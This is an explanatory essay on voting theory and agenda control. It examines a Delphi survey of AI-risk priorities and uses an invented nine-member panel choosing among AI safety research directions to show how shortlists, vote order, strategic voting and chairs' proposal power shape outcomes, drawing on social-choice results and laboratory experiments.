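The top five concerns and the top five risks by severity have only three risks in common. Lower down, the two rankings can differ much more. For example, overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth among the concerns and twentieth by severity.

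This difference does not prove that the format of the question changed the experts' priorities, because the results within each list are close. The five highest severity averages lie within 0.05 points of one another. If specialists in a field typically differ by even half a point, an average over 71 of them is uncertain by about 0.06, more than the gap between first place and fifth. Saeri and colleagues do not follow the order strictly either. Their conclusion names false information among the most important risks but leaves out competition between developers, which scored higher.

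The concern shares are no more secure. They can't be shares of all 272 experts, because 58 people would be 21.3% and 59 would be 21.7%, and the published figure is 21.6%. The largest group that fits all five percentages is 213, one fewer than the 214 who completed every round. If that was the group, 57 experts named weapons and cyberattacks, 50 named concentrated power, 47 named disinformation, and 46 named each of the other two. If four experts had changed their answers, one of the last two concerns could have tied for second. In a group of that size, chance alone typically moves a share of 22% by about three percentage points.

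The labels also make the lists look more different than they are. All three information risks appear in the table, but false information is on the severity list, while disinformation and loss of consensus reality are on the other. Loss of consensus reality is the danger that AI-generated content leaves people without a common set of facts. Someone worried about the whole subject had to decide which of these overlapping labels to include among their three choices.

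Specialists rated severity, while all the experts could vote on concerns. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may find risks outside their own field more salient, perhaps because they know those risks mainly from public debate. However, the experts' choices did not simply follow the size of each field. The largest fields were AI systems whose workings nobody can explain, with 163 experts, and governance failure, with 155, but neither reached the top five concerns.

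The questions also differ in meaning. Concern can reflect how likely a harm is, how many people it would touch, how unfair it seems and whether anyone is dealing with it. Saeri and colleagues' other explanation is that experts worry about things the severity scale does not capture well. Overreliance fits this explanation, because the study defines it to include emotional dependence on AI and weaker social ties, which none of the scale's ten kinds of harm plainly covers.

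Finally, the two questions count an expert's opinion differently. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, an interactive chart of the results, illustrates the severity average with an expert who puts 20 points on negligible harm, 30 on minor, 30 on substantial, 15 on severe and 5 on catastrophic. That expert contributes 2.55 to the average, but one vote or none on the concerns question.

The study's public data should allow a fairer comparison if the files link each expert's answers. For each risk, a researcher could take only the specialists who rated its severity and compare their ratings with how often they named it. That would remove the difference between the two groups but not the difference between the questions. To isolate the effect of the shortlist, the researcher could count the three risks each expert rated most severe as votes and compare the result with the same people's average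 severity ratings. Experts rated different sets of risks, so the count would have to allow for how many people rated each one.

The priorities a reader takes away depend on which page they open. MIT's public summary, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, includes the top five risks by severity among its main takeaways. MIT's *Delphi findings* charts the concerns and explains that longer bars mark risks that more experts "identified as important or high-priority". An expert who considered ten risks important could still name only three, so a short bar doesn't show that few experts thought the risk important.

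### Why ask for only three

Saeri and colleagues explain in an appendix why they asked for only three choices. Ranking all 24 risks would take a lot of mental effort and produce noisy ranks in the lower part of the list. Experts who tried out the survey found it artificial to rank beyond the first few. Making three choices also resembles the situation of decision-makers who have to pick among competing priorities.

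A serious objection to the Borda count, which Saari favours, is that it gives differences at the bottom of a ranking as much weight as differences at the top. On a list of 24, moving an item from 20th place to 10th adds ten points, as much as moving it from 11th to first. But a panellist may have thought hard about the top of the ranking and hardly at all about the bottom. If tired panellists also leave the last items in the order the form presented them, a larger panel will not cancel out the bias. A top-3 vote does not count the order of items below third place.

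The same reasons do not explain why the survey did not ask experts to rank their three choices. Ranking three risks takes a few seconds, and pilot testers objected only to ranking further down the list. With ranked choices, the team could have counted first choices alone, first and second choices, and all three. If weapons and cyberattacks had led all three counts, readers would know that the result did not depend on the length of the shortlist.

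The comparison with decision-makers is weaker. A minister choosing three risks to act on would also ask what can be done about each, and Saeri and colleagues did not ask about that. Many funders support far more than three things. A top-3 vote gives little information about which items deserve eighth, ninth and tenth place, so finding the best ten items calls for a longer shortlist than finding the best three.

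Survey researchers have long compared ratings with rankings for similar reasons. Ratings are easy to give, but people can call everything important. Rankings prevent that, but they take more effort, and an item can move up only if another moves down. Duane Alwin and Jon Krosnick tested the difference in *The Measurement of Values in Surveys* (1985), using the General Social Survey, a large survey of American adults. Some people rated how important various qualities are in a child, such as honesty or obedience. Others chose the three most desirable qualities and the three least important, then picked the single most desirable and the single least important.

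Both methods put the qualities in a similar order for the public as a whole, but they showed different patterns among individuals, such as which values tended to go together. The similar overall order fits the evidence from real elections, where the order often stays the same when the method changes. The differences among individuals are a reason for caution about using shortlists to divide experts into camps. When people have only three choices, naming one risk leaves fewer for the others, so two concerns can look like alternatives even if the same people hold both.

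Alwin and Krosnick's respondents were members of the public judging familiar qualities. Experts judging 24 technical risks might be more consistent because they know the subject, or less consistent because the list is longer and the labels overlap.

### Using scarce choices strategically

So far, every panellist has voted sincerely. A shortage of votes gives them reasons not to, and the nine panellists show how.

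When each panellist may name one direction, interpretability (A) wins with four votes. The two panellists who prefer D put capability evaluations (B) second and A last. The one who prefers C puts B second and A third. Their favourites won't win, but if all three name B, it wins by five votes to four, and each gets their second choice instead of their third or fourth. Their opinions about AI safety haven't changed, but an observer would conclude that most of the panel considers B the top priority.

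When panellists may name up to three directions, model security (C) wins with nine votes, because everyone has it in their top three. Four panellists put D above C and C third: the two whose favourite is D, one who ranks A first and D second, and one who ranks B first and D second. If these four leave their third space blank, C drops to five votes and D wins with seven. D could not win under any point scheme if panellists ranked the directions sincerely.

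The words "up to" make it easy to withhold a vote. If the form required exactly three names, these panellists would have to replace C with their last choice. A would then win with eight votes, and three of the four would have helped elect their least favourite direction. Requiring a full list makes withholding a vote riskier, but it also makes panellists name directions they don't support.

A panellist can also leave out an item that seems certain to win and use the vote on something else. The Delphi experts chose up to three risks, so someone who expected weapons and cyberattacks to lead comfortably might have used all three choices on subjects they thought neglected. If many experts reason like this, the most widely shared concern loses votes because they expect others to choose it.

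All of these tactics depend on knowing roughly how the others will vote. Experts in a Delphi study can learn this because they see the group's answers between rounds, and they reply anonymously. Showing panellists the running totals of a shortlist helps them learn from one another, but it also lets them see which votes they can safely move. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study had little to gain from such tactics because no money depended on the outcome, but members of a funding panel who work in the fields they are judging have more to gain.

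Brams and Fishburn (2002), in their survey of voting procedures, describe an alternative called approval voting, in which each voter can give a full vote to as many items as they like. This would have let the panellists who abandoned C and D support B without dropping their favourites, but the four panellists in the second example could still have withheld their votes from model security.

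## How the order of votes can decide the winner

With a shortlist, all panellists submit their choices at once. A panel that must choose one priority can also vote in stages, dropping options as it goes. In voting theory, an agenda is the set of options a group votes on and the order in which it votes on them.

How the order of votes affects the outcome is an old problem. *Sequential voting and agenda manipulation* (Barberà and Gerber, 2017) traces it to a letter that the Roman senator Pliny the Younger wrote in AD 105. Robin Farquharson used the letter extensively in *Theory of Voting* (1969), one of the founding books of the modern study of agendas.

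### Two ways to vote in stages

Parliaments mostly use one of two procedures. Under the amendment procedure, members vote between the first two options on the list, then between the winner and the third option, and so on until one option is left. *Parliamentary Voting Procedures* (Bredereck, Chen and colleagues, 2015) lists the parliaments of the United Kingdom, Sweden, Finland and Switzerland, along with the US Congress, as using this procedure.

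Under the successive procedure, members vote on one option at a time. The first option to win a majority is adopted, and voting stops. If members reject every other option, the last one wins by default. Germany, France, Spain and Norway are among the countries that use this procedure.

An expert panel can end up using either procedure without naming it. It is using an amendment procedure if the chair asks whether each new option is better than the current favourite, and a successive one if the chair asks whether to back each option in turn and stops at the first yes.

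### Majorities that run in a circle

On the invented nine-member panel, five members prefer interpretability (A) to multi-agent safety (D), five prefer D to capability evaluations (B), five prefer B to model security (C), and five prefer C to A. These preferences form a majority cycle, even though each panellist's ranking is consistent, because a different group of five makes up each majority. In the two remaining pairings, B beats A and C beats D, also by five to four.

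When majority preferences form a cycle, the organiser can choose the winner by choosing the order of the votes. The table shows which option wins paired votes in four orders, both when everyone votes sincerely and when everyone votes strategically.

| Order of paired votes | Winner, sincere votes | Winner, strategic votes |
|---|---|---|
| C, B, D, A | A | B |
| A, C, B, D | D | C |
| D, A, C, B | B | D |
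| B, D, A, C | C | B |

In the first row, B beats C, D beats B, and A beats D, so the panel chooses interpretability (A). A majority prefers B to A and another prefers C to A, but the panel never voted on either pair.

An option in the opening pair has to beat all three rivals to win. Only a pairwise winner can do that, and this panel has none, so neither option in the opening pair can win and entering late is an advantage. The last option wins in 18 of the 24 possible orders. Multi-agent safety, which could not win under any system of points, wins in six of them.

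Sincere voting is harder to define when members accept or reject options one by one. Bredereck and colleagues assume that members accept an option only if they prefer it to everything still to come. On the nine-member panel, no option is the favourite of five members while three or more options remain, so the panel always rejects the first two. The winner is whichever of the last two most members prefer, and the organiser influences the result by choosing which two come last. For example, A wins if the organiser leaves A and D until last.

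### Reasoning backwards

Panellists who know one another's rankings can work out where each vote leads by reasoning backwards from the last one. Under the order C, B, D, A, the final vote is between A and the winner of the earlier votes. No vote follows it, so everyone votes sincerely. A would lose to B or C but beat D.

The vote before that is between D and the winner of the opening vote. Since D would then lose to A, choosing D means choosing A. If D is up against B, the panel is in effect choosing between A and B, and B wins by five votes to four. Two panellists whose favourite is D vote against it, because a win for D would lead to A, their last choice. If D is up against C, C wins for the same reason.

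That leaves the opening vote between B and C. The winner will also win every later vote, so panellists can pick the one they prefer. B wins, again by five to four.

Barberà and Gerber write this reasoning as a formula for each procedure. For an order x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, with an odd number of voters:

- paired votes: the winner is the majority's choice between the winner of (x₁, x₃, …) and the winner of (x₂, x₃, …)
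- one by one: the winner is the majority's choice between x₁ and the winner of (x₂, x₃, …)

The second formula compares the last two options, then compares the winner with the option before them, and so on to the front of the list. These are the same contests as in sincere paired votes with the list reversed. Strategic panellists who decide one by one in the order A, D, B, C therefore choose A, as sincere panellists do in paired votes in the order C, B, D, A.

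Counting all 24 orders under both procedures gives the number in which each option wins.

| Procedure and voters | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired votes, sincere | 2 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Paired votes, strategic | 0 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| One by one, sincere | 4 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| One by one, strategic | 2 | 10 | 6 | 6 |

Interpretability (A) can't win a series of strategic paired votes, whatever their order, because C beats both A and D, the only option that A beats. Social choice theorists say that C covers A, and a covered option never wins such a series.

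### Which procedure is easier to manipulate

Farquharson analysed only three options. *Agendas in legislative decision-making* (2021) credits Nicholas Miller and Jeffrey Banks with extending the theory to any number of options. Under strategic voting, an organiser who chooses the order of a successive procedure can get any option in the top cycle, the smallest group whose members beat every option outside it. All four options on the nine-member panel are in the top cycle. The amendment procedure limits the organiser to a subset of the options that no other option covers.

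Barberà and Gerber extended the comparison from simple majorities to every possible voting quota. With strategic voters, if one option beats all the others and none beats it, the chair can't manipulate either procedure, because every order gives the same winner. If there is no such option, the chair can choose the order to make at least as many different options win under the successive procedure as under the other, and sometimes more.

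They also found that a higher quota doesn't stop the order of votes from deciding the winner. The set of profiles for which the order can't matter is largest under a simple majority, which is awkward for panels that require 70% or 80% agreement. In their model, the later option stands unless enough people vote to keep the earlier one. Suppose the nine panellists adopted that rule and required six votes. Every majority on the panel is five to four, so no earlier option could reach the quota, and the last option would win.

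Bredereck and colleagues compared the two procedures on the assumption that people vote sincerely. Under both, a computer can quickly find an order that makes a given option win, if one exists, so the difficulty of the calculation wouldn't stop a chair who knows the votes from finding one. Like Barberà and Gerber, they favour paired votes. *On the Parameterized Complexity of Controlling Amendment and Successive Winners* (2025) repeats this ranking for the order of votes and also examines how well the two procedures withstand other forms of interference.

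Evidence conflicts on how strategically real voters behave. Bredereck and colleagues cite research that found strategic voting in the US Congress, but also a study of the Norwegian parliament in which successful strategic voting was very rare. Curello and Sinander (2020), in *Agenda-manipulation in ranking*, consider sincere voting the norm even in Congress. Experts who meet for one afternoon know much less about one another's rankings than legislators who have voted together for years, so most of them probably can't do the backward reasoning even if they want to.

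### Every voting rule rewards some dishonesty

Voters can gain by voting strategically under other procedures too. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved that no significant voting system without chance can prevent this. Mark Satterthwaite independently proved the same result in work published in 1975.

The theorem covers rules that always name a single winner and let voters rank the options in any way. If at least three options can win, either one voter dictates the result or, for some combination of preferences, a voter can get a better result by misreporting theirs. The handbook chapter *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* calls such misreporting "manipulation" without implying that it is wrong.

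One member of the nine-member panel can change the winner by voting against their own preference. If everyone votes sincerely under the order C, B, D, A, the winner is A. But a panellist who ranks D first, then B, C and A, can vote for C over B in the opening vote. C then beats B by five to four and goes on to beat D and A, so the panellist gets their third choice instead of their last.

The theorem shows only that such opportunities exist for some set of opinions, not how common they are or whether voters notice them. Even so, an organiser can't eliminate strategic voting by finding a better rule.

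### McKelvey's theorem

A cycle among four options lets the organiser choose any of the four. When the options can vary continuously, as the shares of a budget do, the organiser may be able to reach almost any outcome. McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, considered options that differ on at least two dimensions, such as the amounts for research and regulation. Each voter has an ideal point and prefers whichever option is closer to it. Unless some point is unbeaten, which almost never happens with two or more dimensions, a chain of majority votes leads from any point to any other.

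In a simple example, three panellists divide £30 million among three research directions, and each cares about only one of them. They start with £10 million for each direction. The chair, who favours the first direction, proposes 15, 15 and 0, and the first two panellists vote for it. The next proposal is 20, 0 and 10, which the first and third prefer. The last is 29, 1 and 0. The first panellist votes for it, and so does the second, whose direction would otherwise get nothing. After three proposals, each passed by a majority, the first direction has nearly all the money.

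McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, showed that the result holds even if voters don't judge options by their distance from an ideal point, as long as their preferences are continuous and no two voters' preferences coincide locally. A chain of votes can end at an option that every voter likes less than some available alternative.

The chair's power depends on further conditions, which Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, set out:

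- The chair knows every voter's preferences.
- Voters vote sincerely, even when they barely prefer one option to the other.
- The existing policy is the first option in the voting, not the last.
- The chair may introduce as many options as needed, however different they are.

Feld and colleagues studied how long the chain of votes has to be. They drew the smallest circle that touches every median line, a line with no more than half of the voters' ideal points on either side. The smaller this circle, the closer the voters are to having an unbeaten option, and the more steps the chair needs to move the outcome away from the centre. Moving it towards the centre is much easier, and they concluded that realistic agendas will probably end in the central area. A chair is therefore less able to steer an expert panel with time for five votes than the theorem alone would suggest, unless the panel's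 members disagree as completely as the three in the budget example.

### One proposal against a fallback

If only the chair can make proposals, the chair can steer the outcome without a cycle or a long series of votes. The panel can only accept the proposal or live with the fallback, which is whatever happens if it refuses. Romer and Rosenthal (1978) introduced the standard analysis of this situation in *Political resource allocation, controlled agendas, and the status quo*, with local votes on public budgets in mind.

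Suppose panellists disagree about how much to spend on model security, and the middle panellist wants £10 million. The fallback is £4 million. If this panellist dislikes overspending and underspending equally, they will accept anything up to £16 million, because 16 is no further from 10 than 4 is. In general, with m for the middle panellist's ideal amount and q for a fallback below it:

highest amount the panel will accept = 2m − q

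A chair who wants the largest possible budget will propose £16 million, or a pound less to be safe. With a fallback of zero, the chair could get £20 million. With a fallback of £10 million, the chair could get no increase. The worse the fallback is for the voters, the more power the proposer has, which is why Romer and Rosenthal (1979), in *Bureaucrats Versus Voters*, emphasised the fallback, which they called the reversion point. For a funding panel, the fallback might be that the money goes unspent this year, and members who dread that may approve a list they don't like much.

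The fallback matters on the nine-member panel as well. A chair who favours A and can make one proposal can get it chosen only if the fallback is D. If the fallback is B or C, five panellists will vote against A.

More rounds can remove this obstacle, even if the panellists are strategic. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) studies a chair who makes a new proposal after each vote instead of fixing the list in advance. With enough rounds, the chair gets their favourite if, for every other option, there is one that both the chair and a majority prefer to it.

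Suppose the nine panellists' fallback is C, and the chair ranks the directions A, D, B, C from best to worst. The condition holds because majorities prefer B to C, D to B, and A to D, and so does the chair. With three rounds, the chair proposes B, then D, then A.

Foreseeing this doesn't help strategic panellists. If they reject B in the first round, C remains the fallback, and the chair will propose B and then D in the two rounds left. The choice in the first round is therefore between ending with A and ending with D, and five of the nine prefer A. The same reasoning applies in the second round, and in the third A beats D in a direct vote.

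C covers A, so the chair could not have led strategic panellists from C to A with any list of proposals fixed in advance. Ali and colleagues note that flexibility could in principle reduce the chair's power, because a chair without a fixed list can't commit to proposals they won't want to make when the time comes. Under the paper's condition, flexibility doesn't reduce the chair's power.

The outcome depends on the chair's whole ranking, not only their favourite. A chair who ranks the options A, B, C, D would be stuck at B, because the only option that a majority prefers to B is D, which the chair likes less. Ali and colleagues also point out that the chair needs a deadline. Other researchers have found that the chair has much less power when the group can reopen the matter indefinitely. A panel that must settle a budget by the end of the day has such a deadline.

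### When the panel has to produce a full ranking

Most priority-setting panels have to rank a list rather than choose one winner. Curello and Sinander studied a committee that ranks items by voting on pairs, in an order the chair chooses. Once the committee has placed X above Y and Y above Z, it counts X as above Z without a vote. The chair doesn't know how anyone will vote.

They showed that the chair can do as well as if they had known. One method is insertion sort, which computer scientists use to put lists in order. The chair first holds a vote between their two least favourite options. They then match their third least favourite against the top option on the list so far, then the second, and so on until it wins or reaches the bottom. They add the remaining options in the same way, ending with their favourite.

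Suppose the chair of the nine-member panel ranks the directions A, D, B, C. The chair asks for a vote between B and C, and B wins. D then beats B, the top of the list so far, and A beats D. After three votes the panel has adopted the chair's ranking, with interpretability first.

A chair who ranks the options D, B, C, A would start with C against A, then put B against C and D against B. Each vote again goes the chair's way, and the panel puts interpretability last, though neither chair broke a rule or misled anyone.

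When majority preferences form a cycle, any ranking must contradict at least one of them. The ranking B, C, A, D contradicts only one of the six majority preferences, the one for D over B. The ranking A, D, B, C contradicts three. Because the committee never voted on those three pairs, the minutes would show agreement at every step.

The method does not guarantee the chair's own ranking. If the panellists voted differently, the final ranking might be much further from the chair's, but no other order of votes would have produced one that was unambiguously better from the chair's point of view. The result assumes that a panellist's vote on a pair doesn't depend on earlier votes. The sequence effects in the research panel that Criscuolo and colleagues studied suggest this is only roughly true.

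### When the order hardly matters

A pairwise winner, if there is one, wins sincere paired votes in any order, because it beats every option it meets. It can still lose under the successive procedure. Bredereck and colleagues give an example with three voters, who rank the options a > b > c, b > a > c and c > a > b. Option a beats each of the others by two votes to one. But if the group votes on a first, only the first voter accepts it, because the other two voters' favourites are still to come. The group then votes on b, which beats c. A pairwise winner is sure to win a sincere successive vote only if it is one of the last two options in the order.

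Strategic voters would avoid this mistake. The third voter would see that rejecting a leads to b, their last choice, and would accept a. In this case, strategic voting protects the majority's preference.

Cycles cannot occur when opinions are single-peaked, a pattern Duncan Black identified in the 1940s. Miller (2014), in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*, includes this pattern among the foundations of the field. Opinions are single-peaked if the options can be placed in a line so that each person has a favourite point and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. Opinions about the share of a budget that should go to governance research are probably single-peaked, since someone who wants 20% will usually prefer 30% to 40%. When opinions are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd, the middle voter's favourite beats every alternative.

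Opinions on the nine-member panel are not single-peaked. If they were, the options could be arranged on a line so that only the two at the ends ever came last on a ballot. But A comes last on four ballots, B on three and D on two. Research directions differ in many ways, so there is little reason to expect experts to rank them along a single line. Ali and colleagues add that a chair can escape a one-dimensional question by bundling it with others, since majority preferences over the combined packages may then form a cycle.

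Real ballots seem to contain few cycles. Bredereck and colleagues tested 135 sets of complete rankings, each with between 5 and 14,081 voters, from a public library of preference data. For each set, they calculated the share of losing options that could have won under some voting order if everyone voted sincerely.

| Number of options | Sets of rankings | Paired votes | One by one |
|---|---|---|---|
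| 3 or 4 | 108 | 0% | 15.7% |
| 7 or more | 27 | 3.5% | 8.1% |

The zero means that all 108 smaller sets had a pairwise winner, so the order would not have mattered in any of them under paired votes. The successive procedure could still have been manipulated. Only 27 sets have longer lists, which are closer to what AI risk panels face. The library also contains only what researchers happened to donate, so it can't show how often a panel of 15 specialists would produce a cycle. Compared with the sets in the library, though, the nine-member panel looks unusual.

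The order of votes matters less when the decisions are independent. If a panel votes yes or no on unrelated proposals and each needs only a majority, sincere votes give the same results in any order. In *Agenda control as a cheap talk game*, Casella (2011) gave each committee member one bonus vote to use on any proposal, so that the order could matter, and calculated that a chair who controlled the order would gain very little. Proposals that share a budget are not independent, because money for one leaves less for the next. A chair who controls more than the order may also have more power. In a separate paper on choosing which issues to vote on, Barberà and Gerber found that a chair can sometimes keep an issue from reaching a vote.

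### Voting on the reasons or on the conclusion

An organiser also chooses which questions the panel votes on. Suppose a panel of three will treat a risk as a priority only if it is both likely and severe.

| Panellist | Likely? | Severe? | Likely and severe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the panel votes on the two premises, it finds the risk likely by two to one and severe by two to one, so the risk is a priority. If it votes directly on the conclusion, it decides by two to one that the risk is not a priority. Each panellist's views are consistent, but the three majority opinions contradict one another.

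The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that this problem extends beyond majority voting. No method that treats all panellists alike and all propositions alike can turn every possible set of consistent individual judgments into a complete and consistent group judgment. Franz Dietrich later analysed the choice of propositions as a form of agenda manipulation.

A panel can avoid contradicting itself by voting on the propositions in turn and letting earlier results settle later ones where logic requires it. *The Condorcet set* examines this method, which can produce three different findings from the same three opinions, depending on the order of the votes. If the panel starts with the two premises, it has to accept that the risk is likely and severe. If it starts by rejecting the conclusion and then finds the risk likely, it has to find that the risk is not severe, although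 two of the three members think it is. If it rejects the conclusion and then finds the risk severe, it has to find that the risk is not likely.

Longer packages have the same problem. *Complexities of Majority Voting* (Miller, 2015) describes five voters and three issues on which each majority position wins by three to two, yet no voter agrees with the majority on all three. A panel that voted separately on three parts of a research programme could adopt a programme that none of its members wanted.

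Voting on premises gives a funder reasons to publish, and the panel's answer on severity remains useful if new evidence changes its view of likelihood. But the published reasons may support a conclusion that most of the panel rejects. Voting on premises also encourages strategic answers. Panellist 2 thinks the risk is likely but does not want it to be a priority, and can keep it from becoming one by voting "not likely".

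Surveys that average scores also involve a choice between voting on premises and voting on the conclusion, though it is less visible. O'Brien and colleagues asked separately about importance and tractability and multiplied the two averages, which amounts to voting on premises. Asking directly whether each research area deserved the money would have been a vote on the conclusion, and it might have produced a different list.

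## Experiments on agenda control

The calculations for the nine-member panel assume that every panellist votes by the same rule and that the organiser knows every ballot, but neither is guaranteed in a real group. In the 1970s the researchers Michael Levine and Charles Plott tried out agenda control on a large flying club they both belonged to.

The club had to choose the size and composition of its aircraft fleet. Plott and Levine (1978), in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, recount that earlier meetings had cut the possible fleets from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, but members disagreed strongly about those that remained. The club was to decide by majority vote at a single meeting. The two researchers had their own preferences about the fleet and an opportunity to shape the agenda.

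A meeting can't compare several hundred fleets one pair at a time, so its agenda has to consist of broader questions that each remove many fleets at once. A club might, for example, settle how many aircraft to own before it discusses which types. Every answer rules out fleets that members might have chosen later, so whoever writes the questions also decides which comparisons the members never make.

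Levine and Plott (1975), in *On Using the Agenda to Influence Group Decisions*, use the club's vote and several series of laboratory experiments to argue that the way an agenda groups the options is a major influence on what a group chooses, that a mathematical model can capture this influence, and that the discovery has practical importance. Their 1978 article concludes more cautiously that within some range of circumstances it seems possible to "control a group's decision by controlling only the agenda", and adds that nobody yet knows the limits of that range.

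The club's vote is weak evidence by itself. The members never decided the same question under a different agenda, and the people who reported the result had also designed the agenda and wanted a particular fleet. Laboratory experiments avoid both problems. The experimenters pay each participant an amount that depends on which option the group adopts, and these amounts vary between participants, so the experimenters know everyone's ranking and can test the same rankings under several agendas.

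### Choosing between groups of options

When a vote is between two single options, a sincere voter picks the one they prefer. The choice is less obvious when the vote is between two groups of options, with a later vote inside the winning group. A voter might back the group that contains their favourite, avoid the group that contains their last choice, or judge which group looks better on average. They might also predict which option would win in each group and compare the two.

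The example of the nine panellists shows how much the agenda matters. Suppose the chair splits the four research directions into two pairs, and the panel first chooses a pair and then a direction within it. The table shows the winner for each split if all nine vote by the same rule.

| First vote | Back the pair with your favourite | Avoid the pair with your last choice | Look ahead to the final vote |
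|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, or C and D | B | C | B |
| A and C, or B and D | C | C | C |
| A and D, or B and C | A | B | B |

A chair who favours interpretability (A) would group it with multi-agent safety (D), perhaps as "long-term research", and group capability evaluations (B) with model security (C) as "practical safeguards". If panellists vote for the pair containing their favourite, the first pair wins by six votes to three and A then beats D. If they vote against the pair containing their last choice, the first pair loses by the same margin.

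A chair therefore has to know how people vote as well as what they want. Eckel and Holt (1989) make this point about committees that follow a fixed series of two-way votes in *Strategic Voting in Agenda-Controlled Committee Experiments*. Participants at first voted myopically, considering only the current vote, and voted strategically more often as they gained experience. They learned more from meeting again with the same preferences than from being told how many voters held each set of preferences.

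People attending their first meeting are most likely to vote myopically. This matters for panels that meet once, because a chair who can count on myopic votes can plan an agenda around them.

### Whether groups settle on the stable option

An agenda matters less if groups tend to reach the same outcome whatever the procedure. The obvious candidate for that outcome is an option that no majority would give up for another, which game theorists call the core. If one-to-one votes produce no ties, the core is the pairwise winner.

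Fiorina and Plott (1978), in *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule*, tested whether committees reach the majority-rule equilibrium, the option that no majority would vote to replace. Palfrey (2014), in *Experiments in Political Economy*, describes their design. The options were points on a blackboard. Each of the 65 committees had five members, whose payments fell as the outcome moved away from their own best point. A committee started from a point that paid every member little. Any member could propose another point, and a majority could vote to adopt it or to end the meeting.

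When a core existed, it predicted the outcomes better than any of the 15 rival theories the researchers considered, but few committees chose it exactly. In one series 3 of 10 did, and the average outcome was (60, 72) when the core was at (61, 69). In another, 7 of 40 did.

The researchers then moved one member's best point slightly, which removed the core. Under McKelvey's theorem, a chain of majority votes could now lead almost anywhere, but the outcomes still clustered in one region, about as before. This fits the argument by Feld and colleagues that outcomes are hard to move away from the centre when opinions are nearly balanced.

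Later experiments varied the procedure. Palfrey reports that outcomes still clustered around the core when committees had to vote on one dimension at a time, and that restricting communication made little difference. But some apparently minor rules mattered a great deal. Fiorina and Plott calculated that 17 of the 40 outcomes in their first series would have been different if they had ended each meeting as soon as a proposal had beaten five others, assuming members behaved the same way. When other researchers charged every member a fee each time a proposal passed, outcomes were more scattered, and some committees never left the bad starting point.

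Fairness can also pull a group away from the core. In Isaac and Plott's experiment with three-person committees, the core was also a fair option, giving everybody a reasonable payment. Cheryl Eavey and Gary Miller therefore designed an experiment in which the core and the fair option were different, and the fair option won 8 times out of 10. Palfrey describes a rival explanation by Salant and Goodstein, that people don't bother to overturn an option for a small gain. Both the core and the fair option were stable under that explanation, so the result doesn't prove that participants cared about one another's payments.

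Committees also seem less likely to choose the core when they decide repeatedly. Sauermann (2016), in *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule Revisited*, reused two sets of preferences from Fiorina and Plott and had committees with fixed preferences decide many times. Outcomes drifted away from the core, and the absence of a core had no noticeable effect. Members who keep meeting may share the gains over several decisions, which a theory of single votes leaves out. If so, the core predicts the choices of a one-day panel better than those of a standing committee.

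Some theorists explain the clustering by the uncovered set, the options that no other option covers. Palfrey notes that most outcomes in the older experiments fall inside this set, but that it is often so large that this is a weak test. Sauermann points out, in the abstract of a 2021 experiment posted by the University of Cologne in *New Article in Journal of Experimental Political Science*, that the theory assumes strategic voters. Laboratory participants, however, often vote sincerely.

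### Chairs who set the order

Giving one member control over proposals moves the outcome in a predictable direction. Palfrey describes an experiment by Roger Kormendi and Plott in which one of five members could block any proposal. In theory, this power makes every point on the line between the old core and that member's best point stable, and the outcomes fell close to that line. When a different member held the power, the outcomes moved to the line between the old core and the new member's best point.

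A chair who controls only the order of independent yes-or-no proposals should have much less power. Fischbacher and Schudy, in *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, studied this case with three-member committees voting on three proposals. Each proposal gave one member six points and took two points from each of the others.

If everyone is selfish, all three proposals fail. The last one loses because it has two opponents and there is no later vote in which its supporter could return a favour. Knowing this, opponents of the first and second proposals have no reason to support them either. Yet all three members would gain if all three proposals passed, since each would receive six points and lose four. Members who expect others to return favours may therefore vote for a proposal that costs them points. The first proposal benefits most, because two members still need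 support for their own proposals when it comes to a vote. By the last vote, those two already know whether their proposals passed.

In some sessions a computer chose the order at random, and in others one member, the chair, chose it. The 225 participants played twelve rounds and changed partners each time, so that nobody could build a reputation. (The sessions took place in 2008 and 2009, although the article appeared in 2020.)

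Chairs took advantage of the order and gained from it, especially when everyone could see how each member had voted. Members who did well out of the chosen order supported the chair's proposal more often, and those who did badly supported it less often, mostly in secret ballots, but members did not object to agenda control in general. This punishment was too weak to stop chairs from favouring themselves. Chairs also returned favours more often than other members did, and committees with a chair passed more proposals than those with a random order.

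Trading votes was good for the group in this experiment because each proposal raised the group's total by two points, but it isn't always. In *Agendas and strategic voting*, Holt describes a classroom exercise in which seven voters decide whether to fund a school and a highway. Each project costs every voter $200 and gives $300 to each person who wants it. Four voters want the highway and five want the school, including two who want both. If the class votes on the projects separately, both pass. Together they cost $2,800 and bring $2,700 in benefits, and in a direct vote five of the seven would choose neither project over both. A funding panel that approves proposals one at a time, each by a narrow majority, can end up with a programme like this even if its members make no deals.

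What a chair does with the voting order also depends on how well members know one another's preferences. Fischbacher and Schudy told everyone who would gain from which proposal. In Casella's experiment, preferences were private and ballots secret, and Casella's calculations suggested that a chair would gain little from the order. According to Fischbacher and Schudy, chairs in that experiment used the order to signal their own priorities and did not build coalitions. Panellists from the same small research field may know who would benefit from each proposal, but a panel recruited from many disciplines may be closer to the one in Casella's experiment.

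### Control through subcommittees

Large panels often divide their work among subcommittees. Plott and Merlob (2017), in *Mechanism Design with Public Goods*, tested how far an organiser could steer a group by choosing each subcommittee's members and the options it considers. They call the technique "committee karate".

The researchers ran the experiment on two groups of ten students at the California Institute of Technology. Each group had fifteen options, and a participant earned $2.50 if the group chose their favourite and 17 cents if it chose their last choice. One option was the pairwise winner, beating every other option head-to-head, nearly always by six votes to four. For each decision, the researchers picked a target option, split the group into two subcommittees of five and gave each subcommittee seven options. Each subcommittee chose one, and all ten members then voted between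 the two.

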